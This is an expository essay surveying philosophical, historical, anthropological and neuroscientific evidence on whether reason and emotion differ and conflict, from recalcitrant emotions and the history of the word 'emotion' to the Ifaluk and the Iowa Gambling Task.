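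Other philosophers have tried to say exactly what is wrong with the flyer's fear. *The irrationality of recalcitrant emotions* (Brady, 2009) argues that it inclines her to accept a view of the situation that she has already rejected. *How is recalcitrant emotion possible?* compares her to someone who acts against her own better judgement. Thomason, in *How Should We Feel about Recalcitrant Emotions?*, doubts that she breaks any rule of rationality, and asks by what standard we decide that something is really dangerous. Bears can maul hikers to death, but Yellowstone National Park had 118 million visits over several decades and grizzlies injured only 44 people there. Thomason thinks it would be arbitrary to say whether a hiker's fear should follow the severity of an attack or its likelihood. She adds that recalcitrant emotions are sometimes right, as when people leave a dangerous situation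 because of an unease they cannot explain.

Thomason's example of the bears shows that people can reasonably disagree about what to fear. It matters less for the nervous flyer, whose fear is unreasonable by her own standard. The possibility that her fear is right matters more, because it means she cannot tell from the conflict alone whether to give up the fear or the judgment it conflicts with. Majeed, in *What Not to Make of Recalcitrant Emotions*, doubts that philosophers should use the irrationality of these cases to choose between theories of emotion.

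Recalcitrant emotions support the claim that reason and emotion are different in kind, whichever theory of emotion is right. A person can judge one way and feel another on the same evidence, and further argument changes the judgement but not the feeling. These cases give much weaker support to the claim that reason and emotion typically conflict, because an emotion that rests on a belief usually changes with the belief, as Nussbaum's anger did.

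### Emotions as feelings of the body

William James argued in 1884 that, contrary to common sense, we are afraid because we tremble. We see the bear, our bodies react, and our feeling of that reaction is the fear. His theory easily explains the nervous flyer, whose heart can pound whatever she believes. But a pounding heart is neither warranted nor unwarranted, so James had no good explanation for why we ask people to justify their emotions. The physiologist Walter Cannon also objected that the bodily changes in fear and anger are too similar to distinguish the two emotions. Researchers still disagree about how much the bodily patterns differ.

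Jesse Prinz tried in 2004 to keep James's theory while allowing that emotions can be warranted or unwarranted. He agreed that emotions are perceptions of bodily changes, but argued that these changes also stand for something outside the body, because their function is to occur in response to it. Similarly, a smoke alarm's noise means fire because the alarm's function is to detect fire, and the noise is a false alarm when burnt toast sets it off. The racing heart of fear stands for danger, and fear is mistaken when there is no danger. Because the meaning comes from the function and not from the sensation, two emotions could involve the same bodily changes and still differ.

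Tappolet objects that emotions are too unreliable to represent anything in this way, since we are afraid of many harmless things. That is not decisive if function is what matters, because a fire alarm set off mostly by toast still has the function of detecting fire. A better objection is that Prinz explains how fear can be mistaken but not how it can be unreasonable, since an alarm can go off when there is no fire but we don't blame it for failing to consider the evidence.

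Prinz later gave up this account for a different reason. Writing with Daniel Shargel in 2018, he noted that anything with the right function could represent danger, including a judgement with no bodily element, so the theory gave the body no essential role. They proposed instead that fear prepares the body for escape, and so presents the situation as something to escape from. This makes the body essential, but it raises the problem of warrant again, because we can still ask whether someone who ran away had anything to run from.

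### Fitting, useful and good

An emotion fits its object when the object really has the feature the emotion presents it as having. Fear fits what is dangerous, and anger fits a slight. Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson argue that whether an emotion fits is a separate question from whether it is useful or morally good to have. Their best-known illustration is amusement at a sexist joke. If the joke is funny, amusement fits it, though it may also be wrong to be amused, and unwise to laugh if others will think badly of you. They call overlooking such conflicts the "moralistic fallacy", according to a review of their book *Rational Sentimentalism* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

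In another of Thomason's cases, Tom envies his colleague Betty and is pleased to hear that her paper has received its fifth journal rejection. His pleasure is petty, but he has not misunderstood anything, because her failure is just what an envious person wants. Robert Roberts disagrees, arguing that envy wrongly presents its target as a competitor. This dispute is about what envy represents, so Roberts is not simply inferring from envy's nastiness that it is mistaken.

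The two standards can also diverge the other way. Milona describes a father who has a reason to admire his daughter's performance in the school play because his admiration will raise her self-esteem. That is a good reason to want to admire it, but unlike the fact that she never missed a line, it has no bearing on whether the performance was admirable.

The distinction complicates the claim that reason should rule the emotions. That claim may mean that we should feel only what fits the facts, whatever serves us best, or what a good person would feel. Tom's pleasure fits the facts, but a good person would not feel it.

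### What to think about

De Sousa argued that emotions answer to reason and also help it in a way that reasoning cannot, by limiting which facts we consider. Anyone deciding what to do could take account of an unlimited number of facts, almost all of them irrelevant. A hiker facing a bear could consider its weight, the price of her boots or the date of the next election. She cannot check every fact for relevance, because the checking would never end, and if she reasons about which facts to check, she must first decide which considerations are relevant to that. Something other than reasoning therefore has to limit the facts. Philosophers call this the frame problem, after a difficulty in artificial intelligence. De Sousa thought emotions solve it by controlling what strikes us as important. Fear fixes the hiker's attention on the bear, its movements and the ways to escape.

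He also explained how emotions come to do this. As small children we learn each emotion from typical scenes, which he called paradigm scenarios, each made up of a kind of situation and the normal responses to it. Stories and art later refine these scenarios. When a new situation resembles one of them, the emotion brings a ready-made sense of what matters. The scene can be the wrong one, as when an adult keeps a childhood fear of clowns.

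Seager develops the proposal that emotion is nature's solution to the problem. *Quick and Smart?* describes a growing consensus that creatures with limited time and attention need emotions, though an infinite mind might not. On this view recalcitrance is useful, because a fear that vanished as soon as we judged ourselves safe could not prompt us to check a judgement that might be fatally wrong. But emotions sometimes direct attention badly, as when a man in love overlooks plain evidence that his partner is deceiving him.

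Critics reply that people also pick out what is relevant through habits, learned skills and cues in their surroundings. An experienced driver notices brake lights ahead and ignores the color of the cars, with little or no emotion. A second difficulty is circularity. The hiker feels fear rather than curiosity because she has already registered the bear as a threat, so some sorting of what matters must come before the emotion. De Sousa could answer that a crude cue, such as a large shape moving towards her, is enough to start the fear, which then guides the rest of the sorting. But something other than emotion would still make the first selection. *The frame problem between cognition, emotions, and decision-making* (2026) is a recent attempt to settle how much of the problem emotion can solve.

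De Sousa's argument shows that explicit reasoning cannot set its own agenda from scratch, which counts against the view that reason could rule alone. It does not show that emotion must set the agenda, because a creature with good enough habits might do without it. Nor does it show that emotion should have final authority, since a person can notice that fear has fixed her attention on the wrong thing. Herbert Simon had earlier described emotion as an interruption that redirects attention to urgent needs, and Damasio's somatic markers are meant to narrow down options before we deliberate. Damasio's version can be tested, because it predicts that people who lose the emotional signals should decide badly even when their reasoning is intact.

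## Evidence from history, ethnography and language

Plato, the Stoics, Descartes, Hume and the modern philosophers of emotion belong to one tradition, and the later writers had read the earlier ones. They may have found it natural to contrast reason with emotion because they inherited the contrast. Historians have therefore tried to find out when the contrast took its present form, and anthropologists and linguists have looked for people who do not make it.

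### How "the emotions" entered English

According to the historian Thomas Dixon, in *From Passions to Emotions*, English-speaking writers on the mind before 1800 did not yet group states such as anger and fear under one heading defined by contrast with the intellect. They wrote about passions, affections, sentiments and appetites. During the nineteenth century nearly all such writers switched to "the emotions". Dixon finds this as striking as if they had suddenly replaced a term like "memory" or "will".

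The word "emotion" is older than its modern meaning. *"Emotion": The History of a Keyword in Crisis* (Dixon, 2012) traces it to French. John Florio used it in his 1603 translation of Montaigne's essays and apologised to readers for such "uncouth" terms. It then meant a physical disturbance, so a writer could speak of the emotion of a tree in the wind or of a restless crowd. In the eighteenth century it came to mean the bodily stirrings that accompany a feeling, and then, loosely, the feeling itself.

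Theorists of that period usually distinguished passions from affections. The distinction came from Christian theologians who partly agreed with the Stoics. Augustine and Thomas Aquinas accepted that passions were violent, could conflict with reason and could lead a person into sin. But they rejected the Stoic ideal of freedom from passion, because a Christian ought to feel love and compassion. Augustine thought that anyone who no longer trembled with fear or suffered from sorrow had lost his humanity. Aquinas placed the passions in the part of the soul that responds to the senses, and the affections in the will, which he also called the intellectual appetite.

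The words "passion" and "affection" let people praise one feeling and condemn another without judging feeling as a whole. The physician Thomas Cogan noted in 1802 that people often used "passion" for evil propensities and "affection" for virtuous ones, such as those of parents and friends. People could also easily describe an affection as reasoned. The American preacher Jonathan Edwards wrote in 1746 that "Holy affections are not heat without light", meaning that they arise from something the mind has understood.

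Thomas Brown, professor of moral philosophy at Edinburgh, dropped the distinction in lectures first published in 1820. Dixon quotes him dividing the internal states of the mind into "our intellectual states of mind, and our emotions". Brown described emotions as vivid feelings that arise when we consider something, and admitted that he found the term hard to define exactly. By about 1850 most English-language writers had adopted his category. Psychologists began to divide their textbooks the same way, as Alexander Bain did with *The Senses and the Intellect* and *The Emotions and the Will*. The word appealed to people who wanted a science of the mind free of theology, because English Bibles often mention passions and affections but not emotions.

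Dixon thinks the belief that emotions are bodily, involuntary and irrational took hold when psychologists abandoned the older vocabulary, in which an affection could be warm and also rational and voluntary. He thinks Robert Solomon was wrong to blame rationalist philosophers and Christian theologians for it.

Dixon makes a strong case that the category of emotion is recent, but the opposition between reason and something else is much older. Plato set reason against appetite, the Stoics set it against passion, and the theologians agreed that passions could oppose it. These theologians separated reason and the affections from the passions, whereas Brown and his successors separated all thought from all feeling. This is a good reason to distrust general statements about how emotion affects reasoning, since they group a sudden rage with a parent's lasting love. Dixon suggests that psychologists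 bring back some version of the older distinction, and notes that the philosopher Paul Griffiths has proposed a similar split between primitive "affect programs" and "higher cognitive emotions".

### Ifaluk and the Ilongot

The anthropologist Catherine Lutz did fieldwork on Ifaluk, a Micronesian atoll of 430 people. In *Situation Based Emotion Frames And The Cultural Construction of Emotions* (1981), she reported that the islanders did not distinguish emotion from thought and had no single word for either. Their word *nunuwan* covers both thinking and feeling, and *tip-* covers will, desire and feeling. In a passage quoted in Fox's *Expressions of Austronesian Thought and Emotions* (2018), Lutz adds that the islanders traditionally believed that thought and emotion both happened in the gut. They considered understanding and showing emotions correctly a sign of maturity, and they recognised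 mental illness by a lack of both emotional and practical understanding.

They also defined particular emotions differently from Americans. When the psychologist Joel Davitz gave 50 Americans a checklist of phrases describing anger, 72 percent ticked one about rising blood pressure, and more than half ticked a faster pulse and clenched fists. Lutz's informants explained *song*, which she translates as "justified anger", by describing situations, such as a pig eating the food you have just made or someone refusing a legitimate request. *Song* is typically a response to a broken rule or a violated value, even if nobody has suffered. Having to obey a valid rule that frustrates your wishes produces a different state, *ngush*.

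The islanders did, however, make distinctions similar to those English speakers make. When Lutz asked them to sort words into groups, they separated the emotion words from the others, although they had no name for the group. They distinguished *nunuwan* from *tip-*, which is more wilful and comes more from individual desire than from social intelligence. Their word *ngush* describes a person who wants one thing but accepts a rule that requires another, a conflict Plato would have recognised. People can have an idea without having a word for it. English speakers, for example, have no trouble thinking about the day after tomorrow, although English has no single word in common use for it.

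Rubinstein (1989), an anthropologist who reviewed Lutz's later book and called it marvellous, asked whether it was about emotions or only about talk about emotions. People have feelings that they cannot put into words, or that their culture barely describes. Lutz in effect answers that nobody has privileged access to an emotional reality beneath the talk. But if so, her fieldwork shows that people on Ifaluk do not *speak* of thinking and feeling as separate, but not whether the two are separate processes in their minds. She proposes that "cognition" and "affect" are the two ends of a continuum, along which the processing of events becomes more immediate and more tied to action. On this view the two do not differ sharply in kind, but the ends could still differ a great deal.

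Michelle Rosaldo studied the Ilongot, a people of Luzon in the Philippines who practised headhunting until the 1970s. They attribute feeling to the *rinawa*, or heart, along with thought, awareness and concentration. Rosaldo concluded that feeling always takes its shape from thought and that thought is full of emotional meaning, and she called emotions "embodied thoughts". She named her 1980 book *Knowledge and Passion* after two Ilongot terms, *bēya* and *liget*. *Liget* is an angry energy, abundant in young men, that makes them work hard in the gardens as well as kill. *Bēya* is the knowledge people acquire as they grow up, which gives *liget* a direction.

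The Ilongot distinguished knowledge from passion and expected knowledge to guide passion. They thought even a mature person needed passion, since someone without *liget* would get nothing done. Plutarch said much the same against the Stoics. The Ilongot are therefore poor evidence for the claim that only Westerners divide the mind in this way, and better evidence that the Stoic ideal of a life without passion is unusual.

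Neighbouring peoples vary too. Fox's survey mentions a Marquesan who said that "the belly thinks", and the Hawaiian *na'au*, the innards, as the seat of both intelligence and feeling. But it also mentions Javanese labourers whom Clifford Geertz heard theorising enthusiastically about reason and passion. They separated inward feelings from outward actions and thought that each had to be put in order independently.

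### "Emotional" as a criticism

Lutz also applied her method to Americans. In "Emotion, Thought, and Estrangement" (1986), later a chapter of *Unnatural Emotions*, she argued that they contrast emotion with both thought and estrangement, meaning coldness or detachment from other people. In her account, they rank emotion below thought, seeing it as irrational, uncontrolled, physical and female, but above estrangement, seeing it as a sign of warmth and commitment. "Unemotional" can therefore be a compliment for a surgeon but seldom is for a husband. Lutz says in the book that both attitudes rest on the belief that emotion is basically biological and inside the individual, with culture in a minor role.

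Lutz's essay shows that the ranking of reason above emotion comes with a set of associations, including one with women. Americans don't generally accept the authority claim, that reason should rule, on the essay's evidence. They accept it in some settings and reject it in others.

The philosopher Genevieve Lloyd traced that association in *The Man of Reason* (1984). A table of opposites that Aristotle attributed to the Pythagoreans lists "male" with "limit", "light" and "good", and "female" with "unlimited", "darkness" and "bad". Philo of Alexandria, in the first century, compared reason to a man and sense perception to a woman. Descartes thought his method was open to everyone, including women, but it required leisure and withdrawal from practical life, and few women had either. Lloyd argued that thinkers formed their ideals of reason partly by describing what men should leave behind, which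 they called feminine. She doubted that praising "feminine" feeling would solve the problem, because the same history had produced that idea of the feminine. She did not claim that what is true differs for men and women.

Alison Jaggar argued in "Love and Knowledge" (1989) that the ideal of dispassionate judgement benefits dominant groups. People regard women and other subordinate groups as more emotional, so the ideal makes those groups seem less credible before they have said anything. Jaggar thought the dispassionate inquirer was a myth, because what we notice and investigate depends on what we care about. She also argued that "outlaw" emotions, which do not fit the accepted view of a situation, can be useful evidence. For example, a woman who feels uneasy at a joke that everyone else finds harmless may have noticed something the others missed.

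The link between reason and men was not universal even among the philosophers Lloyd discussed. Plato's *Republic* allows women with the right abilities to become rulers. The link also does not refute the authority claim, because people can apply a sound standard unfairly, as when a teacher who rightly values clear writing gives girls lower marks for equally clear work. Showing that the standard itself is wrong requires a further argument, such as Jaggar's point about caring and noticing. Like de Sousa's argument about attention, that point concerns where inquiry starts, and it does not show that emotion should decide what the inquiry concludes.

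Experiments suggest that being seen as emotional can count against women more than men. In "Words Like Weapons" (2022), Frasca, Leskinen and Warner had people read about a disagreement between a man and a woman. They judged the woman's arguments less legitimate if the man called her emotional, but calling a man emotional did not have the same effect. In Salerno and Peter-Hagene's "One Angry Woman" (2015), people thought they were deliberating online with other jurors, one of whom disagreed with the rest. Participants became less sure of their own verdict when the dissenter was an angry man, but more sure when the dissenter was an angry woman making the same arguments word for word.

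People also apply the label "emotional" unevenly. Lisa Feldman Barrett and Eliza Bliss-Moreau (2009) showed participants photographs of men and women with emotional expressions and told them what had happened to each person to cause the expression. Participants were still more likely to say the women were "emotional" and the men were "having a bad day".

These studies used short written scenes, photographs or scripted messages, and mostly North American participants, so they do not show how large the effect is between people who know each other. But they cast doubt on the everyday impression that emotional people argue badly, which is one source of support for the conflict claim. That impression is weak evidence if observers call some people emotional more readily than others and then rate their arguments lower because of the label.

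### The Chinese heart-mind

If the division were a purely Western invention, early Chinese texts should lack it, because their authors had no known contact with Greek philosophy. Translators often render the Chinese word *xin* as "heart-mind", since it means both the physical heart and the part of a person that thinks and feels. Many scholars have taken this as a sign that early Chinese thinkers did not separate thought from emotion, or mind from body.

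Slingerland and Chudek (2011), in *The Prevalence of Mind–Body Dualism in Early China*, collected passages containing *xin* from texts written before 221 BCE, the end of the Warring States period, and had readers code how each passage used the word. *Xin* was the only organ that writers regularly contrasted with the physical body. Over the Warring States period, writers associated *xin* less with emotions and increasingly treated it as the only place where higher thinking happens.

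Klein and Klein (2012), in *Did the Chinese Have a Change of Heart?*, objected that the change over time mostly reflects genre. Poems mention grieving hearts far more often than philosophical treatises do, so a collection with more treatises in its later part will seem to show hearts becoming more intellectual. They also thought that the coding scheme could mislead, and that scholars disagree too much about when the texts were written to date a trend. Slingerland and Chudek replied in the same issue of the journal. The genre objection is a serious problem for the claim about change, but less of a problem for the finding that writers contrasted *xin*, and no other organ, with the body.

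That finding is about mind and body, which a person can separate without separating reason from emotion. In *Mind and body in early China*, Slingerland defends only a "weak" dualism as a psychological universal, in which mind and body differ in quality and may be in tension but also interact. Emotions could be on either side of that division.

Xunzi, a Confucian philosopher of the third century BCE, calls liking, disliking, joy, anger, sorrow and delight the feelings that belong to our nature. He says that deliberation occurs when a feeling arises and *xin* chooses on its behalf. He observes that people want to live more than anything and yet sometimes choose to die. They still want to live, but their *xin* does not approve of living on those terms and overrules the desire. Xunzi thought that good order depends on whether what *xin* approves is right, not on how many desires a person has.

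Xunzi's argument is very close to Plato's about the thirsty man who refuses to drink. Xunzi claims that feeling and deliberation are different, that they can conflict and that deliberation should rule, although he uses a single word, *xin*, for heart and mind. Mencius, writing a few generations earlier, held that the *xin* that feels compassion is the beginning of benevolence, which makes a feeling part of moral judgement. Chinese thinkers evidently disagreed about the role of feeling, as the Greeks did, so they must have been able to distinguish it from deliberation.

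### Comparing thousands of languages

Jackson, Watts and colleagues, in *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure* (2019), compared emotion words in 2,474 languages. They looked for words that name two emotions, such as a Persian word that means both grief and regret. If many languages in a family use one word for the same pair, their speakers probably think of the two emotions as similar. The researchers drew a network of these links for each language family. The networks varied a good deal, but those of families spoken near each other were more alike, which suggests that emotion concepts spread by contact as well as by descent. In every family, however, emotions differed mainly in how pleasant they are and how much they arouse the body.

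This is good evidence that people everywhere sort their feelings in partly the same way. We can learn little from it about whether they separate feeling from thinking, because the researchers started with a list of emotions and studied how languages group them. A language could use the same word for "fear" and "think" and still group emotions by pleasantness, as other languages do.

The linguist Anna Wierzbicka (1992) argued in *Talking about emotions* that "happiness", "fear" and "anger" are artefacts of English, just as *liget* is of Ilongot and *song* is of Ifaluk, so scientists should not treat the English words as names for universal emotions. Yet she and her colleagues also hold that every language has words meaning "think", "feel", "want" and "know", which they use to define everything else. If they are right, people everywhere have the words to contrast thinking with feeling, even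 where nobody has made a theory of the contrast. This is hard to test against a case like Ifaluk, however, because where one word covers both meanings, Wierzbicka can count it as two words that sound alike, whereas Lutz would count it as a single word expressing one idea.

According to Hoemann et al. (2023), in *What we can learn about emotion by talking with the Hadza*, the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, also do not fit some Western assumptions about emotion. Compared with Americans, they described emotional events more through actions, bodily sensations, immediate needs and other people's experiences, and less through private mental states. Lutz had identified bodily symptoms as typical of the American view, but the Hadza talk about bodily sensations too, so it is difficult to define a Western conception of emotion by a single list of features.

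### The dispute over universal emotions

In *The Universality of Emotion*, Irish (2025) reviews how eight fields have dealt with the broader question of whether emotions are universal. Irish cites a survey in which 88 percent of the emotion researchers questioned agreed that there is compelling evidence for universals in some aspect of emotion. Researchers disagree fiercely about whether particular emotions, such as anger, occur everywhere. Historians are nearly united against universality, and anthropologists have been divided since the 1980s. Irish thinks the opposition between the two camps has become unhelpful, and notes that scholars in both have usually argued without defining "universal".

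Melford Spiro was among the anthropologists who disagreed. In the same 1984 volume as Rosaldo's essay on embodied thoughts, he criticised cultural determinism and argued that feelings and the way they work depend less on particular cultures than on the "transcultural characteristics of a generic human mind". In his view, anthropologists had shown that peoples have different ideas about feelings, and had wrongly inferred that the feelings themselves work differently.

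Ilongot men told Rosaldo's husband Renato, also an anthropologist, that rage at a death made them want to take heads, but he thought there must be a deeper explanation. He came to believe them after Michelle Rosaldo died in a fall during fieldwork in 1981 and he was overcome by rage as well as grief. His experience is some evidence that the link between grief and rage does not depend on Ilongot culture, though it is only one man's, and he had already spent years listening to Ilongot explanations.

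Whichever side of this dispute is right, it remains unsettled whether the division between reason and emotion has a cultural origin. Anger could be universal even if only some peoples oppose it to reason, and people everywhere could distinguish feeling from deliberation even if each language classifies feelings differently.

### From origin to truth

The evidence only partly supports the claim that the division between reason and emotion is Western, which is usually why people who call it a Western myth think it is false. The English category of emotion dates from the nineteenth century, as does the habit of opposing all emotion to thought. But the idea that a person can deliberate against what she feels appears in Xunzi, and a similar idea appears on Ifaluk and among the Ilongot.

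Like germ theory, the division could have a local origin and still be true everywhere, but a local origin could weaken the argument that we all feel the division and so it must be real. If Europeans had come to believe in it only because they read Plato and Brown, and would have believed it however their minds worked, their sense that it is obvious would not be evidence that it is true. Other evidence, such as that from brain injuries, would be unaffected.

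The argument from recurrence has the same weakness. If Greek and Chinese thinkers reached similar conclusions independently, they may have noticed the same fact about the mind, or they may have shared a bias. Slingerland and Chudek favor the second explanation for early China, interpreting the change in *xin* as a drift towards a cognitive bias that all people share. People with such a bias would believe that mind and body are distinct whether or not they are. Recurrence is therefore much stronger evidence against the cultural-origin claim than for the kinds claim.

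A culture may also make the division real by teaching it. Lutz points out that people who do not value a mental skill, such as intuition, practise it less. Dixon similarly says that psychological categories shape the mental lives they describe. Children taught to calm down before deciding may grow up to feel first and deliberate afterwards, while children on Ifaluk, who learn that feeling well is part of thinking well, may not. The conflict claim could then be true of one people and false of another. To find out, researchers would have to compare how people in both places make decisions, not only their vocabularies.

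The kinds claim is less likely to depend on upbringing in this way. If an injury took away a woman's fear and left her reasoning intact, fear and reasoning would be separable in her, whether she called them by two English words or by *nunuwan*.

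## Evidence from brain damage

In the 1980s the neurologist Antonio Damasio, then at the University of Iowa, began studying a man whose decisions had become disastrous after a brain injury. The injury seemed to have taken away his feelings but spared his reasoning.

### Elliot

*Descartes' Error* (1994) made famous the case of a man Damasio calls Elliot. Elliot had a family and a good job when he developed a brain tumour. The tumour and the operation to remove it destroyed tissue on both sides of his brain, mainly in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC). Afterwards he still spoke well and remembered facts, but at work he might spend a whole afternoon deciding how to sort a pile of documents. He lost his job, went into business with a disreputable partner, went bankrupt and divorced twice.

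Psychological tests did not reveal what was wrong. *The somatic marker hypothesis* (Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence, 2006), a critical review of Damasio's theory, reports that Elliot scored normally or better on tests of working memory, attention, mental flexibility and knowledge of social conventions. Damasio then noticed that Elliot described his own ruin with no sign of sadness. When the researchers showed him pictures of burning houses and injured people, he said that such things no longer moved him as they once had. Other patients with vmPFC damage also reacted weakly to emotional pictures, and Damasio concluded that the loss of feeling caused the bad decisions.

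Elliot's case is strong evidence that the reasoning measured by tests is not enough for good decisions. It is weaker evidence for Damasio's explanation, because the injury may have flattened Elliot's feelings and separately damaged something else that decisions need, such as the ability to compare the value of different options. The tests were also easier than life in that they came with a defined problem and a clear stopping point. Damasio compared Elliot with Phineas Gage, an American railway foreman who survived an iron rod passing through his head in 1848 and reportedly became reckless afterwards. Gage's case adds little, because he never took modern tests and the historian Malcolm Macmillan disputes Damasio's account of him.

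### The somatic marker hypothesis

Damasio proposed that the body helps us choose by reacting to options before we have finished thinking about them. He called these reactions somatic markers, from the Greek word for body. Suppose an investor buys shares on a friend's tip:

1. The choice has an outcome. She loses a lot of money.
2. Her body responds. Her stomach tightens, her heart speeds up and she feels bad.
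3. Her brain, chiefly the vmPFC, stores a link between that kind of choice and that bodily state.
4. When another friend offers her a tip, the vmPFC reactivates a version of the state before she chooses.
5. The reactivated state acts as an alarm, and she drops the option or looks at it more warily. If earlier tips had paid off, a pleasant state would have drawn her towards it.

In Damasio's theory, feeling narrows the options, and she can then reason carefully about the few that are left. De Sousa gave emotion roughly the same role, but Damasio also specified a mechanism.

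In step 4, the stomach may tighten again, or the brain may represent the tightening as if it had happened, without waiting for the body. Damasio called the second possibility the "as-if" loop. A marker can also work without the person noticing it. Both additions make the theory more plausible, because people often choose faster than their bodies can react. They also make it harder to refute, because a researcher who finds no bodily response before a choice may have missed a response that occurred only in the brain.

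Without somatic markers, people would have to work out the advantages and disadvantages of every option. Damasio expected such people to dither at length or to pick options that other people would reject at once, and his patient Elliot did both.

### The Iowa Gambling Task

In 1994 Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues introduced a card game to study this kind of failure in the laboratory. The player receives a $2,000 loan of play money and turns over one card at a time from any of four decks, A, B, C and D. The player is told to win as much as possible and to avoid the worst decks. The game stops after 100 cards, but the player does not know this. Every card pays something, and some also carry a penalty. *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data* (Chiu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) lists the payoffs for the first ten cards of each deck, from which the running totals can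 be calculated.

| Deck | Every card pays | Penalties in the first ten cards | Total after eight cards | Total after ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $150, $300, $200, $250 and $350, on cards 3, 5, 7, 9 and 10 | +$150 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | $1,250, on card 9 | +$800 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | $50 each, on cards 3, 5, 7, 9 and 10 | +$250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | $250, on card 10 | +$400 | +$250 |

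Decks A and B lose money over ten cards and C and D make money, but a player can't know that B is a bad deck until it has cost them a lot of money. A player who has taken eight cards from each deck has good reason to think that B is the best, since it has paid $100 eight times without a penalty, twice as much as D. The ninth card carries a penalty of $1,250. B then pays out on the next four cards before the second large penalty, on card 14. After that the penalties become rarer, and a player who persists with B wins ten times in a row between the third and the fourth. *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* (Chiu and Lin, 2007) lists the full sequence card by card.

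The first study compared six patients whose damage included the vmPFC with 44 healthy people. The healthy players gradually moved to C and D, while the patients kept preferring A and B. Healthy players improved when they played again, but Elliot played several times and never learned. The Iowa group described the patients as having "myopia for the future", meaning that they followed the immediate reward and ignored the later losses.

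Neither greed for large wins nor indifference to penalties explains the patients' results in both this game and a later version. To test these explanations, the group reversed the game, so that the good decks carried high immediate penalties and even higher delayed rewards. The patients did badly again, this time by avoiding penalties that were worth accepting.

### Sweating before choosing

According to the theory, healthy players choose well because their bodies warn them. To test this, the Iowa group recorded skin conductance in seven patients and 12 healthy players in 1996. Both groups reacted after they won or lost money. After a while the healthy players also began to react in the seconds before they took a card, and more strongly before a card from deck A or B. The patients developed no anticipatory response. In the theory's terms, they had the bodily response to an outcome (step 2)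 but could not reactivate it before the next choice (step 4). *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task* (Latibeaudiere, Butler and Owens, 2025) reports that people with damage to the amygdala showed no response even to the wins and losses.

In 1997 the group studied when players came to understand the game. They stopped ten healthy people and six patients after the first 20 cards, and then every ten cards, to ask what they knew about the game and how they felt about it. The group judged that healthy players had no idea what was going on until about card 50, when they formed a hunch that some decks were worse. Most could explain the game by about card 80. Yet well before the hunch, they began to avoid the bad decks and to sweat before choosing from them. Three of the ten healthy players never clearly understood the game but still played well, while three of the six patients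 did understand it and still chose badly.

This result seems to support Damasio in two ways. Healthy players apparently chose well before they knew why, and patients who knew which decks were bad could not act on that knowledge. Critics have since challenged the first claim, and the second rests on only three patients.

### What players knew

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the Iowa group's questions were too vague. People often keep tentative ideas to themselves when asked what they know about a game. Maia and McClelland gave 20 students a detailed questionnaire at the same points in the game. The students rated each deck, estimated its average result, and named the deck they would pick if they could use only one for the rest of the game. Another 20 students answered the original questions, and the two groups'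 play was not detectably different.

Maia and McClelland also redefined a good choice. Since the $100 decks are ahead early in the game, they counted a choice as good if it came from one of the two decks with the best average results for that player so far. At every stopping point, starting with card 20, most students could identify one of their two best decks. Almost every student who chose well could also report enough about wins and losses to justify the choice. One of the two exceptions seems to have been choosing at random, and the other gave a sensible verbal explanation. The students' reports were better than their play, perhaps because some were still exploring. Maia and McClelland add that, even in the 1997 study, the evidence that players chose well before they had a hunch was not statistically significant.

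In *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (2005), Bechara, Damasio and colleagues replied that the theory concerns emotional signals, whether or not the person is also conscious of the facts. They noted that Maia and McClelland had tested no patients and recorded no skin responses. They also asked why the patients who knew which decks were bad did not sweat, if sweating is just a result of knowing this.

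That last question is fair, but its answer may not support the theory. The missing response shows that the injury separated knowing about a risk from reacting to it, but the reaction could accompany good choices without causing them. Dunn and colleagues regard the rest of the reply as a retreat, since members of the Iowa group had earlier stressed that unconscious signals guide people before knowledge does. The narrower claim, that people need emotional signals to act on what they know, is still open, and the evidence for it comes from the patients.

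Later work has tended to support Maia and McClelland about healthy players. According to *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, most players knew enough to guide their choices after about 40 cards. Until then, their bodies reacted no differently when they were about to choose from a bad deck than from a good one. Penalties in this early period produced stronger reactions on the bad decks, but only in players who showed that they knew about the decks.

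### Unlearning a first impression

Players have to change their minds about deck B, and the patients may have been unable to do so. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested this by shuffling the cards so that the bad decks no longer looked best at the start. The patients with vmPFC damage then did about as well as the healthy players (Wright and Rakow, 2023, *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities*). Fellows and Farah concluded that the patients mainly had trouble with reversal learning, which means giving up a response that used to be rewarded.

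The Iowa group answered that giving up a response requires a "stop" signal, and that this signal is itself a somatic marker. They pointed out that some vmPFC patients can reverse what they have learned in simpler tasks, and that patients in the card game leave a bad deck after a loss, like everyone else, but go back to it sooner and more often. There is also evidence that a person can play the original game well without being good at reversal. Wright and Rakow describe a study in which people with schizophrenia played the first 100 cards as well as healthy people. When the good decks then changed three times, those with the most severe symptoms of withdrawal and flattened feeling did little better than chance.

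The Iowa reply explains how markers could be involved in reversal, but not why the patients succeeded with the shuffled cards. That version is as uncertain as the original, and the player still has to connect past penalties with a deck before choosing from it, so patients without markers should have failed it too. This is the most damaging result for the theory because the theory is based on these patients. The result does not explain their trouble in daily life, although an inability to revise a first impression could well have kept Elliot loyal to a bad business partner.

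### What healthy players do

The game also depends on healthy people learning to avoid both losing decks. Chiu and colleagues counted the choices from each deck in Maia and McClelland's data. The students who answered the original questions took an average of 14.4 cards from deck A, 27.0 from B, 30.7 from C and 28.0 from D. They had learned to avoid A, but they chose B, which loses money, about as often as D, a deck that makes money. Latibeaudiere and colleagues cite a review in which participants chose B as often as D in 13 of 17 studies.

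Chiu and Lin think that healthy players follow how often they win. In the first ten cards of deck C, five $50 penalties exactly cancel the $50 wins on the same cards, so players may not feel a loss. Chiu and Lin redesigned the game so that these cards became visible losses, while C kept its good total. Forty-eight students then chose C about as rarely as A and preferred B and D, and they did the same when they replayed the whole game. If their bodies were giving them signals about the long run, the signals weren't working well. A simpler possibility is that people learn to like whatever usually pays, which is a poor guide when losses are rare and large.

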